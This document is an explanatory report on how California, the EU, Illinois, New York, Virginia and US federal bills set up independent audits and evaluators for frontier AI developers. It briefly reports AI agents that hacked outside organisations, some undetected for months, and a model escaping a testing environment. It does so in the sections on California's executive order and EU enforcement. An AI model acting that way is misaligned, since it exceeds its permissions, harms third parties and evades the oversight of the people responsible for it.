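| Who approves the private bodies? | Attorney General | A state agency, using the commission's criteria | Government Operations Agency |
| Who writes the safety standards? | Each private body | State commission | Nobody has this duty; each IVO proposes its own methods |
| What does passing do in court? | Defeats most injury and damage claims (from April, creates a presumption of due care) | Nothing at first; from July, counts as relevant evidence | Counts as relevant evidence |
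| Must developers take part? | No | No | No |

### What the signed act says

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency to publish application requirements for independent verification organizations (IVOs), criteria for designating them, and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use.

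In drawing up the criteria, the agency must at least consider whether an IVO can assess the risks of an AI system in operation and identify the metrics behind its assessment. It must also consider whether the IVO has enough technical expertise on its staff, manages its conflicts of interest, and is independent of the company it assesses in its operations and management. The agency has a lot of freedom because it only has to consider these four factors, and the act sets no minimum for any of them.

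An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but it cannot accept terms that make the payment, or its size, depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, though an IVO may still want the client to hire it again next year.

The agency's procedures for suspending or terminating a designation have to take six kinds of failing into account:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
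- material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or required disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

All six grounds concern the IVO's conduct. The 2025 version also let the Attorney General revoke a designation if a certified model caused significant harm or if new technology made the certifier's methods obsolete. The new list omits both grounds, although the agency could perhaps treat outdated methods as a sign of incompetence. California will mostly judge IVOs by their procedures, although Hadfield and Clark wanted governments to judge private regulators by results.

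Starting no sooner than a year after its designation, each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report that summarises its standards and methods, describes relevant changes in its governance or funding, and updates its application. It can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes and justifies the redactions. The act does not require a list of clients, the number of assessments or what the IVO found, so the agency won't see many results. The FTC, by contrast, now requires children's privacy programmes to submit a list of their members.

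The agency must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. As far as practicable, it must let earlier audits count if they met substantially similar requirements. Mondaq expects this to save money for organisations already audited against standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. Somebody would first have to compare the two sets of requirements, because an ISO/IEC 42001 audit need not include any tests of a model.

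### An audit in court

SB 813 does not require anyone to engage an IVO or undergo an audit in order to develop, deploy or operate an AI system in California, although CBS News covered the signing under a headline about laws "requiring independent audits". Failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability. The main legal inducement is that, in a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit done to a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

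The Assembly committee added that wording in July 2026 in response to comments from interested groups. The wording provides only evidentiary weight, the weakest kind of safe harbour, and may add little to existing law. The Consumer Attorneys had argued the year before that courts already considered whether a defendant followed industry standards. In the illustrative calculation above, evidentiary weight saved a developer less than it spent on certification. According to Mondaq, courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but the exact meaning is unclear.

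The text is unclear on at least two points. The sentence does not require that an IVO perform the audit, so an ordinary auditor's work might count too. It also refers to a standard "identified" under the act, but the act does not clearly require the agency to choose safety standards for AI models. The agency must identify existing standards while it develops criteria for IVOs, and its working groups help identify standards, but a standard for choosing good auditors is different from a standard for safe models. Until the agency settles this, a developer cannot know which audit would help it in court.

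### Accredited auditors, but no trustmark

In ISO's vocabulary, California has created a form of accreditation but no certification. The state will attest that an IVO is competent, but not to anything about a developer, a framework or a model. The agency must say prominently on its website that publishing its criteria is not an endorsement of any AI system. An IVO could presumably design its own certificate or seal, but the act does not define what such a mark would mean or who could withdraw it.

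A lack of state endorsement is not necessarily a weakness. OSHA does not endorse individual extension cords either, but it recognises each laboratory for named test standards, so a buyer can find out what the laboratory's mark means. California's act allows IVOs to use different methods and metrics. If two IVOs did so, a buyer would have to read both reports to learn whether the assessed developers had passed comparable tests.

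SB 813 defines a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs around its AI to comply with state law. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so such an audit can probably cover the controls that the developer promises in its framework. An auditor could check whether the developer ran its biological-weapons tests on schedule and applied its safeguards when a model crossed the threshold.

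A framework might call for extra safeguards only once a model can guide an amateur through every step of making a biological weapon. Many experts might think that far too late, but SB 53 does not specify how early a developer must act, so an auditor who checks only legal compliance would have no basis for objecting to the threshold.

The narrower reading seems more likely, because legislators removed language from the June draft that expressly counted an assessment against an advanced safety standard as a covered audit. The act's text does give some support to a broader reading. It defines an IVO by its expertise "in assessing the risks posed by an AI system or model", which is more than the ability to check compliance, and it says that an IVO need not conduct compliance audits to register. A developer can still hire an IVO to judge whether its framework is adequate, but that work would probably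 not be a covered AI audit, and the detailed rules in AB 1405 apply only to covered AI audits.

### Registering the auditors

AB 1405 was initially meant to prepare for future AI audit requirements. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an early version that applied only to audits required by state statute, when no statute required audits of AI. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the bill's author, compared AI audits to the financial audits that reduce risk in capital markets. The Business Software Alliance opposed the bill because it considered AI auditing too immature, and suggested that legislators rely on companies' own impact assessments instead.

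The signed law is broader. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California. According to Mondaq's summary, they must file, among other things, the laws they audit against, any certifications or accreditations they hold and a standard operating procedure that refers to applicable standards. Registered auditors must report material changes within 90 days, keep their audit reports and supporting documents for at least ten years and show their registration number in advertisements.

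The independence rules cover three situations:

- An auditor cannot take a job if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity.
- It cannot evaluate its own earlier work.
- It cannot assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit.

The early version also barred auditors from working for a client within a year of auditing it. Mondaq mentions no such bar in the signed law. If it was dropped, an auditor could review a developer's safeguards and take a job there a few months later, which is a well-known way for assessors to lose their independence.

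Every audit report must state the audit's scope, objectives, and limits, the results with supporting documents, remedies for any deficiencies, and whether the client followed its own internal safety standards. The auditor also signs and dates a statement of compliance. The item on internal safety standards is the most useful for frontier AI, since a safety framework is the obvious example of such standards. The stated limits could also show readers what the auditor did not examine, if the client shares the report. The early version had the auditor give the report to the client, and Mondaq's summary of the signed law mentions no duty to publish it.

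The law assumes that certified public accountants and accounting firms in good standing meet some of the independence and reporting requirements, and the California Board of Accountancy coordinates enforcement against them. Accountants already have a licensing board and professional discipline, which the business associations said AI auditors lacked. But an accounting licence is poor evidence that someone can tell whether a model can find and exploit software flaws.

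The Government Operations Agency can investigate other auditors, remove them from the register and refer them to the Attorney General. But the register will only show which firms have described their methods, so developers and the public will have to judge whether those methods are good.

On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits for operators of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). That July, the Assembly committee had reported that no California bill requiring independent AI audits had ever become law. Chatbot operators may become audit firms' first customers, giving the firms income and practice before anyone requires audits of frontier developers, although the two kinds of audit share only some skills.

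### The governor speeds things up

Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September 2026, nine days after the two laws. It cites AI agents that hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months, and attempts to use AI products to create biological weapons. The order moves the deadline for the IVO requirements, criteria and procedures from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027.

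The auditor register is due by 1 December 2027. The signed order sets that date for the agency to complete its initial duties under section 11549.82 of the Government Code, and Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) also treats it as the register's deadline. Mondaq's summary of the two laws gives that date in one place and 1 May 2027 in another. The rules for designating IVOs are due in May 2027, but SB 813 sets no date for the first designation, so the first IVO could come much later. Mondaq describes IVO status as a tier built on top of registration. If so, auditors will be able to read the criteria for the higher tier seven months before the register has to open.

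Newsom's executive order asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on whether California should change its laws. The order itself cannot create new duties for developers in the way a statute can. The topics included stationing IVOs inside large developers' laboratories, independent verification of safety frameworks and risk assessments, a "kill switch" for frontier models that an IVO would test, and a wider definition of reportable incidents.

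On verification, the order raises the possibility of using standards "determined to be adequate by an independent verification organization". These organizations would then make the final decision on the standards they apply. This would at least stop developers from setting their own standards, but it could also let them choose the organization with the easiest ones.

### The November recommendations

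*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, released on 18 November 2026, mainly proposes that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Independent testing and verification would be compulsory throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

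According to CalMatters, the report recommends that California license IVOs and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or technical expertise. It also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to developers, so that developers would no longer choose who examines them. A surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors would help fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. Developers would have 48 hours, instead of 15 days, to report critical safety incidents.

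These proposals would fill most of the gaps in the September laws. Developers would have to be assessed, and a public standard would let an assessor find a framework inadequate even if the developer had followed it perfectly. The report covers only catastrophic risk, which makes the Chamber's objection about expertise easier to answer than it was for a commission responsible for all of AI. But state officials would still have to write good standards, and keep them up to date, for dangers that few people outside the developers have studied closely.

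Gillian Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised on the report. Like her regulatory markets, the resulting scheme would make participation compulsory and license private assessors. Unlike in her model, the state would write baseline standards as well as set outcomes, although the private bodies might still devise the tests. Developers would also be unable to switch assessors if the state assigned them. That would end the competition on cost and efficiency that Hadfield and Clark wanted, but it would also remove the temptation to pick a lenient regulator. Giving up that competition seems worthwhile for rare catastrophes, because nobody can easily compare regulators by their results.

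None of this is law, and a federal statute could still override whatever California adopts. Legislators can propose new bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December 2026. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has won a seat in Congress, and Newsom, another main figure behind the existing laws, will hand over to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra. Becerra promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law", but the statement CalMatters quotes does not mention audits. Anthropic welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation.

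## How does the European Union combine law, code and company frameworks?

The European Union already has all three layers in force for the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its AI Act, a law that applies in every member state, provides the baseline. A voluntary Code of Practice turns the Act's duties into more detailed commitments, and each developer that signs the Code's safety chapter writes a safety framework under it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises developers directly through its AI Office, and the middle layer has no accredited private bodies like those Hadfield and Clark or Ball proposed.

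### The duties in the Act

Article 53 requires nearly all developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation, tell companies that build on a model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Article 55 adds duties for models with *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. Developers of these models must test them for weaknesses and misuse, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack, according to the summary in Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Releasing a model under an open licence does not remove these extra duties.

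The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would cover only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the EU threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it or add other criteria.

The details on which test results are unacceptable, and whether anyone outside the company has to run the tests, are in the Code rather than in Article 55.

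### From the Code to a company's framework

Independent experts drafted the Code over about nine months, with comments from developers and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

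A signatory has to write a "state-of-the-art" framework covering at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. For each risk, the developer defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. It also has to justify its tiers and leave a safety margin for errors, such as tests that miss some of a model's capabilities. It may develop a model further or release it only if it judges the risks acceptable.

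Developers therefore set their own thresholds, as they do under California's SB 53, but European officials have better grounds for objecting to a lax one. The Code's description of biological risk includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors. A developer that set its threshold at a model able to guide an amateur through every step of making a weapon would have to justify that choice to the AI Office.

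Signatories send the AI Office their unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. They also send a Model Report, normally by the day of release, with the test results and their reasons for going ahead. They need only publish summaries of these documents, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

At least once a year after releasing a model, the developer must itself assess whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed that framework. The Code calls for outside assurance of risk management only "as appropriate", so a company can comply without hiring anyone to audit whether it follows its framework.

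### What signing brings

The Commission judged the Code adequate on 1 August 2025, a day before the duties in Articles 53 and 55 began to apply. It concluded in its opinion that the Code met the requirements of both articles, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed the Code separately and also found it adequate.

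The Commission approved the Code three weeks after publication, whereas the first cross-border codes under the GDPR took three years. However, the Commission had appointed the drafters and run the process, so its approval was hardly an independent check. The Code also has no counterpart to the accredited bodies that monitor companies under a GDPR code.

A developer that signs the Code can follow it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they demonstrated compliance in other ways. But signing does not create the presumption of compliance described earlier. Under Articles 53 and 55, developers can rely on a code until the EU has a *harmonised standard*, a technical standard that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request.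 Complying with such a standard would create a presumption that the developer meets the duties it covers. The Commission can still find that a developer that follows the Code broke the law.

The 2024 text of Article 56, reproduced by SpringLex (2024), also allowed the Commission to approve a code through a separate legal act and give it "general validity" across the EU. The August 2025 opinion only assessed adequacy.

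The Commission listed 21 full signatories at the start of August 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others, such as the Italian internet provider Fastweb, are not known for frontier models, so the total is a poor guide to how many companies have to keep a safety framework. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

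The Act also binds developers that don't sign the Code. They must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance, as xAI must for transparency and copyright. For systemic risk, a non-signatory must explain how its own methods fulfil Article 55. The Code requires external evaluation but Article 55 does not, so a non-signatory could argue that its internal tests are enough. The Commission might well disagree, but it would have to argue why those tests fall short.

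### The rules on external evaluators

Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a signatory must have it tested by qualified independent evaluators as well as its own staff. The Code allows two exceptions.

One exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model whose risks the developer had reason to consider acceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk, and nothing else about it may suggest a material increase. The exception spares developers needless work on smaller models and should exclude any model that clearly advances the frontier.

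The other exception applies when the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then treat the missing evaluation as an additional source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. This is a reasonable answer to the shortage of auditors that business groups cited in California, because the Code creates demand for evaluators immediately and excuses companies only while the market cannot meet it. However, a developer in a hurry could qualify for the exception by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

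An evaluator qualifies by meeting three conditions:

- It has significant expertise in the risk concerned, and skill and experience in evaluating models.
- It has suitable information security.
- It agrees to protect commercial secrets if it needs access to them.

It must also be independent, which the Code defines as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaching conclusions free from the developer's control. The Code does not specify how large a fee would amount to financial dependence.

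The developer must give evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power. Where appropriate, this includes access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests can look less capable than it is. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission.

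After release, a signatory must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access for further research, unless the model falls under the "similarly safe or safer" exception. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

Nobody accredits these evaluators. The developer decides who is qualified and explains its choice in the Model Report, which also includes any evaluation report that confidentiality allows it to share. If it used no evaluator, it has to explain which exception applied. The AI Office can question these explanations, but usually only after the tests are over.

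The AI Office has begun to fill this gap. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop, planned for July, on the independence and qualifications that external evaluators should have. More precise criteria would make it harder to pass off a weak evaluator as a qualified one, but they would not amount to accreditation unless some body examined evaluators against them.

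A European evaluator tests a model but need not examine whether the company follows its framework. A covered AI audit in California generally examines whether the company follows its framework, without having to test the model. A developer could therefore pass either check and fail the other.

### High-risk systems and the CE mark

The AI Act also contains a much more traditional assessment scheme for *high-risk AI systems*. These include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification, and AI that performs a safety function in products such as medical devices. These rules apply to a system with a particular use, while Articles 53 and 55 apply to a model that could have thousands of uses.

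The outside assessor here is a *notified body*, which may not advise on the systems it assesses or help develop them. A company applies to become one through the notifying authority in its member state, usually with an accreditation certificate from the national accreditation body. The authority checks the applicant's competence, staffing, security and independence, then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which can object before the body starts work. The Commission gives each body an identification number and keeps a public list, which shows how many bodies member states have currently designated for AI.

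Where the Act requires a notified body, that body examines the provider's quality management system and the product's technical documentation. It can ask for the training data and run its own tests if the provider's are inadequate. If the system passes, the body issues a time-limited certificate and audits the provider periodically. The provider signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which can be digital if the product is software.

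A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a rebuttable presumption of conformity, so it doesn't have to argue from first principles that its data, for example, are good enough.

However, most of the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk do not require assessment by a notified body. Under Article 43, the provider of a hiring or credit-scoring system assesses its own product. A provider of biometric systems can do the same if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards, but otherwise needs a notified body. AI in a regulated product generally follows the procedure for that product, which for many medical devices involves an outside assessor.

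A CE mark on a hiring system is therefore a first-party declaration in ISO's terms, although a buyer could easily mistake it for a certificate. The buyer can tell by checking for a notified body's number beside the mark, which appears only if such a body took part in the assessment.

| | General-purpose model with systemic risk | High-risk AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the detailed requirements? | Experts appointed by the Commission, though signatories set their own risk tiers | European standards organisations |
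| Who checks before release? | The developer and, under the Code, external evaluators | The provider alone, or a notified body in some cases |
| Who approves the outside assessor? | The developer judges its qualifications | A national authority |
| What does following the requirements bring? | An accepted way to demonstrate compliance | A presumption of conformity |
| Is there a mark? | No | CE mark |
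| When can authorities enforce the rules? | Since 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The dates in the last row show how relying on standards and certifiers can delay rules. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the Commission's proposal to delay them depended on whether harmonised standards and conformity assessment arrangements were ready. The Digital Omnibus, the law that postponed the rules, took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the deadline for the listed uses to 2 December 2027 and the one for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, but left the underlying obligations unchanged, as the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains. The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, helped by a code that the Commission could produce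 without waiting for standards organisations or notified bodies.

### The Commission as inspector

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

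Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the company's documents are insufficient. It can run the tests itself or have the Commission appoint independent experts to run them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission can demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have, including to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and can make the developer switch off logging so that the developer cannot watch the tests.

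The Commission chooses the expert, though the developer can object. It considers shared ownership, management and staff, as well as contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. This is a stronger guarantee of independence than anything the Code provides for evaluators before release. In urgent cases, the Commission can also temporarily keep a model off the market if there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

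The AI Office needs capable staff to use these powers. The people who drafted the Code's safety chapter wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and complained that EU hiring rules made it hard to compete for technical talent. A later report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, found the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts now advises the office, but the EU still faces the hiring problem that regulatory markets were meant to ease.

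The Commission first used its powers in late August 2026 by sending developers formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is probably right, because Mätzler represents model developers and saw the process from their side. One set of requests covered safety and security, including independent external evaluations, and another covered copyright and training data.

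Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that about 10 companies received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients, though a request for information is not a finding that a company broke the law. She added that the Commission had sent guidance on carrying out external evaluations, which need a high level of expertise and enough time.

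By October, the Commission was reviewing the answers and faced a harder case. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The case raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Both companies have signed the Code, which commits them to managing risks during development and to reporting serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. But the Code is only a way to comply with the Act, so it cannot give the Commission power over an unreleased model if the Act does not.

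## Which other American schemes require or promise outside audits?

Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, a step California left optional. Governor JB Pritzker signed the requirement into law on 6 July 2026 as part of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Illinois was the third state to regulate frontier developers, after California and New York, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies it as the first to require independent audits of them. A bipartisan bill in Congress would create a similar duty nationwide, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors voluntarily.

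### What an Illinois auditor examines

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the Illinois act borrows much from California's SB 53. The act has the same thresholds, and its audit duty applies only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to check compliance with one section of the law. That section closely follows SB 53's duties on safety frameworks, risk summaries and misleading statements.

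The duty to report safety incidents is in a different section, so an auditor would check incident reporting only against what the framework promises about it. Unreported incidents, however, are among the things an outsider would most want an auditor to look for.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to put the rules into practice. The lead auditor signs the report, which also describes the audit's methods, the kind of information examined and any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it.

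The words "substantially" and "material" leave much to the auditor's judgment. In 2024, Anthropic reported finishing one round of evaluations three days late. An Illinois auditor with access to the test records could find such a lapse but reasonably leave it out as immaterial. A three-week delay for a model that customers were already using would be harder to leave out, and the act contains no guidance on the cases in between.

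As in California, a developer can comply by following its own framework, even a lax one. The assessment of internal controls goes a little further, but it covers how the company is run, and the act does not require the auditor to test a model.

The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are sensible for documents about biological weapons, for example, but they would make it hard for a second auditor to check the first one's work.

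Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removes. It is unclear whether officials can demand the full report, because the act gives them access on request "with redactions" but also exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom of information requests.

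A developer that fails to get an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The same limits apply if it breaks its own framework, so an unfavourable audit could lead to a lawsuit, though only the Attorney General can bring one. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.015% of that revenue. The European Union could fine the same company up to 200 times as much. A developer may well worry more about having to publish an unfavourable report than about the penalty.

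### A duty without a profession

The act has few rules on who can be an auditor. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and best practices. It must also have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. Unlike California's AB 1405, the act does not expressly stop auditors from reviewing their own earlier work.

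James and Chase Malackowski point out in a Chicago Tribune opinion article, republished by The Korea Times, that no board admits these auditors or disciplines them for poor work. They also doubt that any existing group is ready for the job. Large accounting firms know how to audit a company against stated controls but have not yet incorporated expertise in frontier models into their methods. Specialist evaluation labs have that expertise, but they test models instead of auditing compliance, and many have research relationships with the developers. The Malackowskis think the act forbids such relationships. That may be too strict a reading, since the act bans only a "financial interest" and does not define the term.

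The Malackowskis raise this objection but support the act and deny that this is a flaw in it. They argue that new professions usually form after somebody demands measurement. Underwriters Laboratories began testing electrical products in Chicago in 1894, when electrical fires were destroying buildings and manufacturers insisted that their products were safe. Decades earlier, the Chicago Board of Trade had introduced standard grades for grain so that buyers no longer had to inspect every wagon. The two men co-founded AIQA Global, an AI assurance company, and would benefit if a profession formed this way in AI.

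Their examples support the claim that professions can develop quickly, but both had a safeguard against leniency that Illinois lacks. An insurance investigator founded Underwriters Laboratories, and insurers lose money when a dangerous product passes a test. Grain buyers could soon tell if a grader had been too generous. In Illinois, the auditor's client is the developer, and if catastrophes are rare, years could pass before anyone noticed that an audit had been too lenient.

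The delay until 2028 is a better answer. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the delay gives people roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. It also gives audit firms a reason to invest, because developers will have to hire an auditor. California's rules for IVOs and its auditor register are both due in 2027, so a developer could choose an auditor that California had already approved and cite the approval as evidence of competence, though the Illinois act doesn't require it to.

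If a developer hired an obviously unqualified firm, the Attorney General could argue in court that it had not obtained the audit the act requires. Judges would then have to decide what competence means, case by case and after the audit was over. The auditor would face no penalty under the act. From 2029, the emergency management agency must report every year on developments in the field and can recommend changes to the law, such as creating a body that approves auditors.

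A more general problem with compulsory audits is that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are assessed only because the law requires it, according to Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Assessors can then find it harder to persuade a company to make deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's AB 1405, worries more about voluntary tests that companies run to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent them. Both are probably right about some companies, but a reluctant developer that could stay out of a voluntary scheme still has to publish a signed report in Illinois, even if it does only the minimum.

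### New York and Virginia

The original bill for New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have required large developers to hire third-party auditors to verify compliance, but the final law dropped this requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025. In March 2026, she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law, reduced the penalties and delayed enforcement until 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*.

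Virginia started from the voluntary IVO model. As introduced, SB 384 would have let organisations apply to the Virginia Information Technologies Agency for a licence to assess AI models and applications, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *VITA; artificial intelligence, framework, independent verification organizations* (2026). Legislators replaced the licensing scheme with a study. The final version passed the House by 84 votes to 14 and the Senate by 40 to 0, alongside an identical House bill, HB 797. Fathom (2026), which promotes IVOs, called Virginia the first state to advance the model through legislation.

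The act, reproduced in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), gave the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science until 1 November 2026 to report on whether an IVO framework is feasible. The commission must consider the risks from AI used in Virginia, existing standards and methods, what other states are doing and how much a framework would cost. It must also determine whether "identifiable and measurable metrics" exist for levels of risk. That question matters most because, without such metrics, two IVOs could disagree about the same model and no one could tell which was right. The commission has to consider licensing and which agency could run the framework only if it recommends one.

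The Virginia study concerns standards for preventing personal injury and property damage from any AI model or application, including medical chatbots and warehouse robots as well as frontier models. This scope would give IVOs many more potential clients than a dozen frontier developers, but it would also require expertise in many more fields. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to a single state commission because it would need such broad expertise.

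### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It turned one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

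The bill would require developers above its thresholds to register, publish a safety framework, report incidents and undergo annual third-party audits, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk by the same casualty and damage figures as the California and Illinois laws.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, describes two checks. A licensed IVO would assess whether a very large developer's framework, if followed properly, would adequately reduce catastrophic risk. A third-party auditor would certify that the developer complies with it. The federal bill would let an assessor object to a lax framework, which neither the signed California laws nor the Illinois act clearly does.

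A bill summary quoted by Cybersecurity Dive gives both tasks to the IVO. The difference may come from changes between the earlier draft and the bill. It would matter in practice because an IVO that had approved a framework might hesitate to report problems that made its approval look careless, so there is a good case for keeping the tasks separate.

Cybersecurity Dive also reports that, under the bill, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology, would certify the IVOs and receive their audit reports. California's agency, by contrast, will see little beyond each IVO's methods and governance.

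The Foundation for American Innovation likes the bill because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute, where they would soon be out of date. But this leaves IVOs to do much of the work of deciding what "adequate" means, with few established methods to rely on. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law because its third-party audits depend on methods that do not exist yet. It argues that the blueprint presents its steps as a list of duties, even though some have to come before others. The FRONTIER Act would probably face the same difficulty, because CAISI could license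 IVOs well before anyone knew how to judge a framework consistently.

An older Senate bill, S. 2938, would rely mainly on government testers. The Department of Energy would attack models with techniques at least as strong as those it expects real adversaries to use, and would arrange independent assessments where feasible. Developers that refused to take part or released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Illinois caps the total penalty for a first violation at $1 million.

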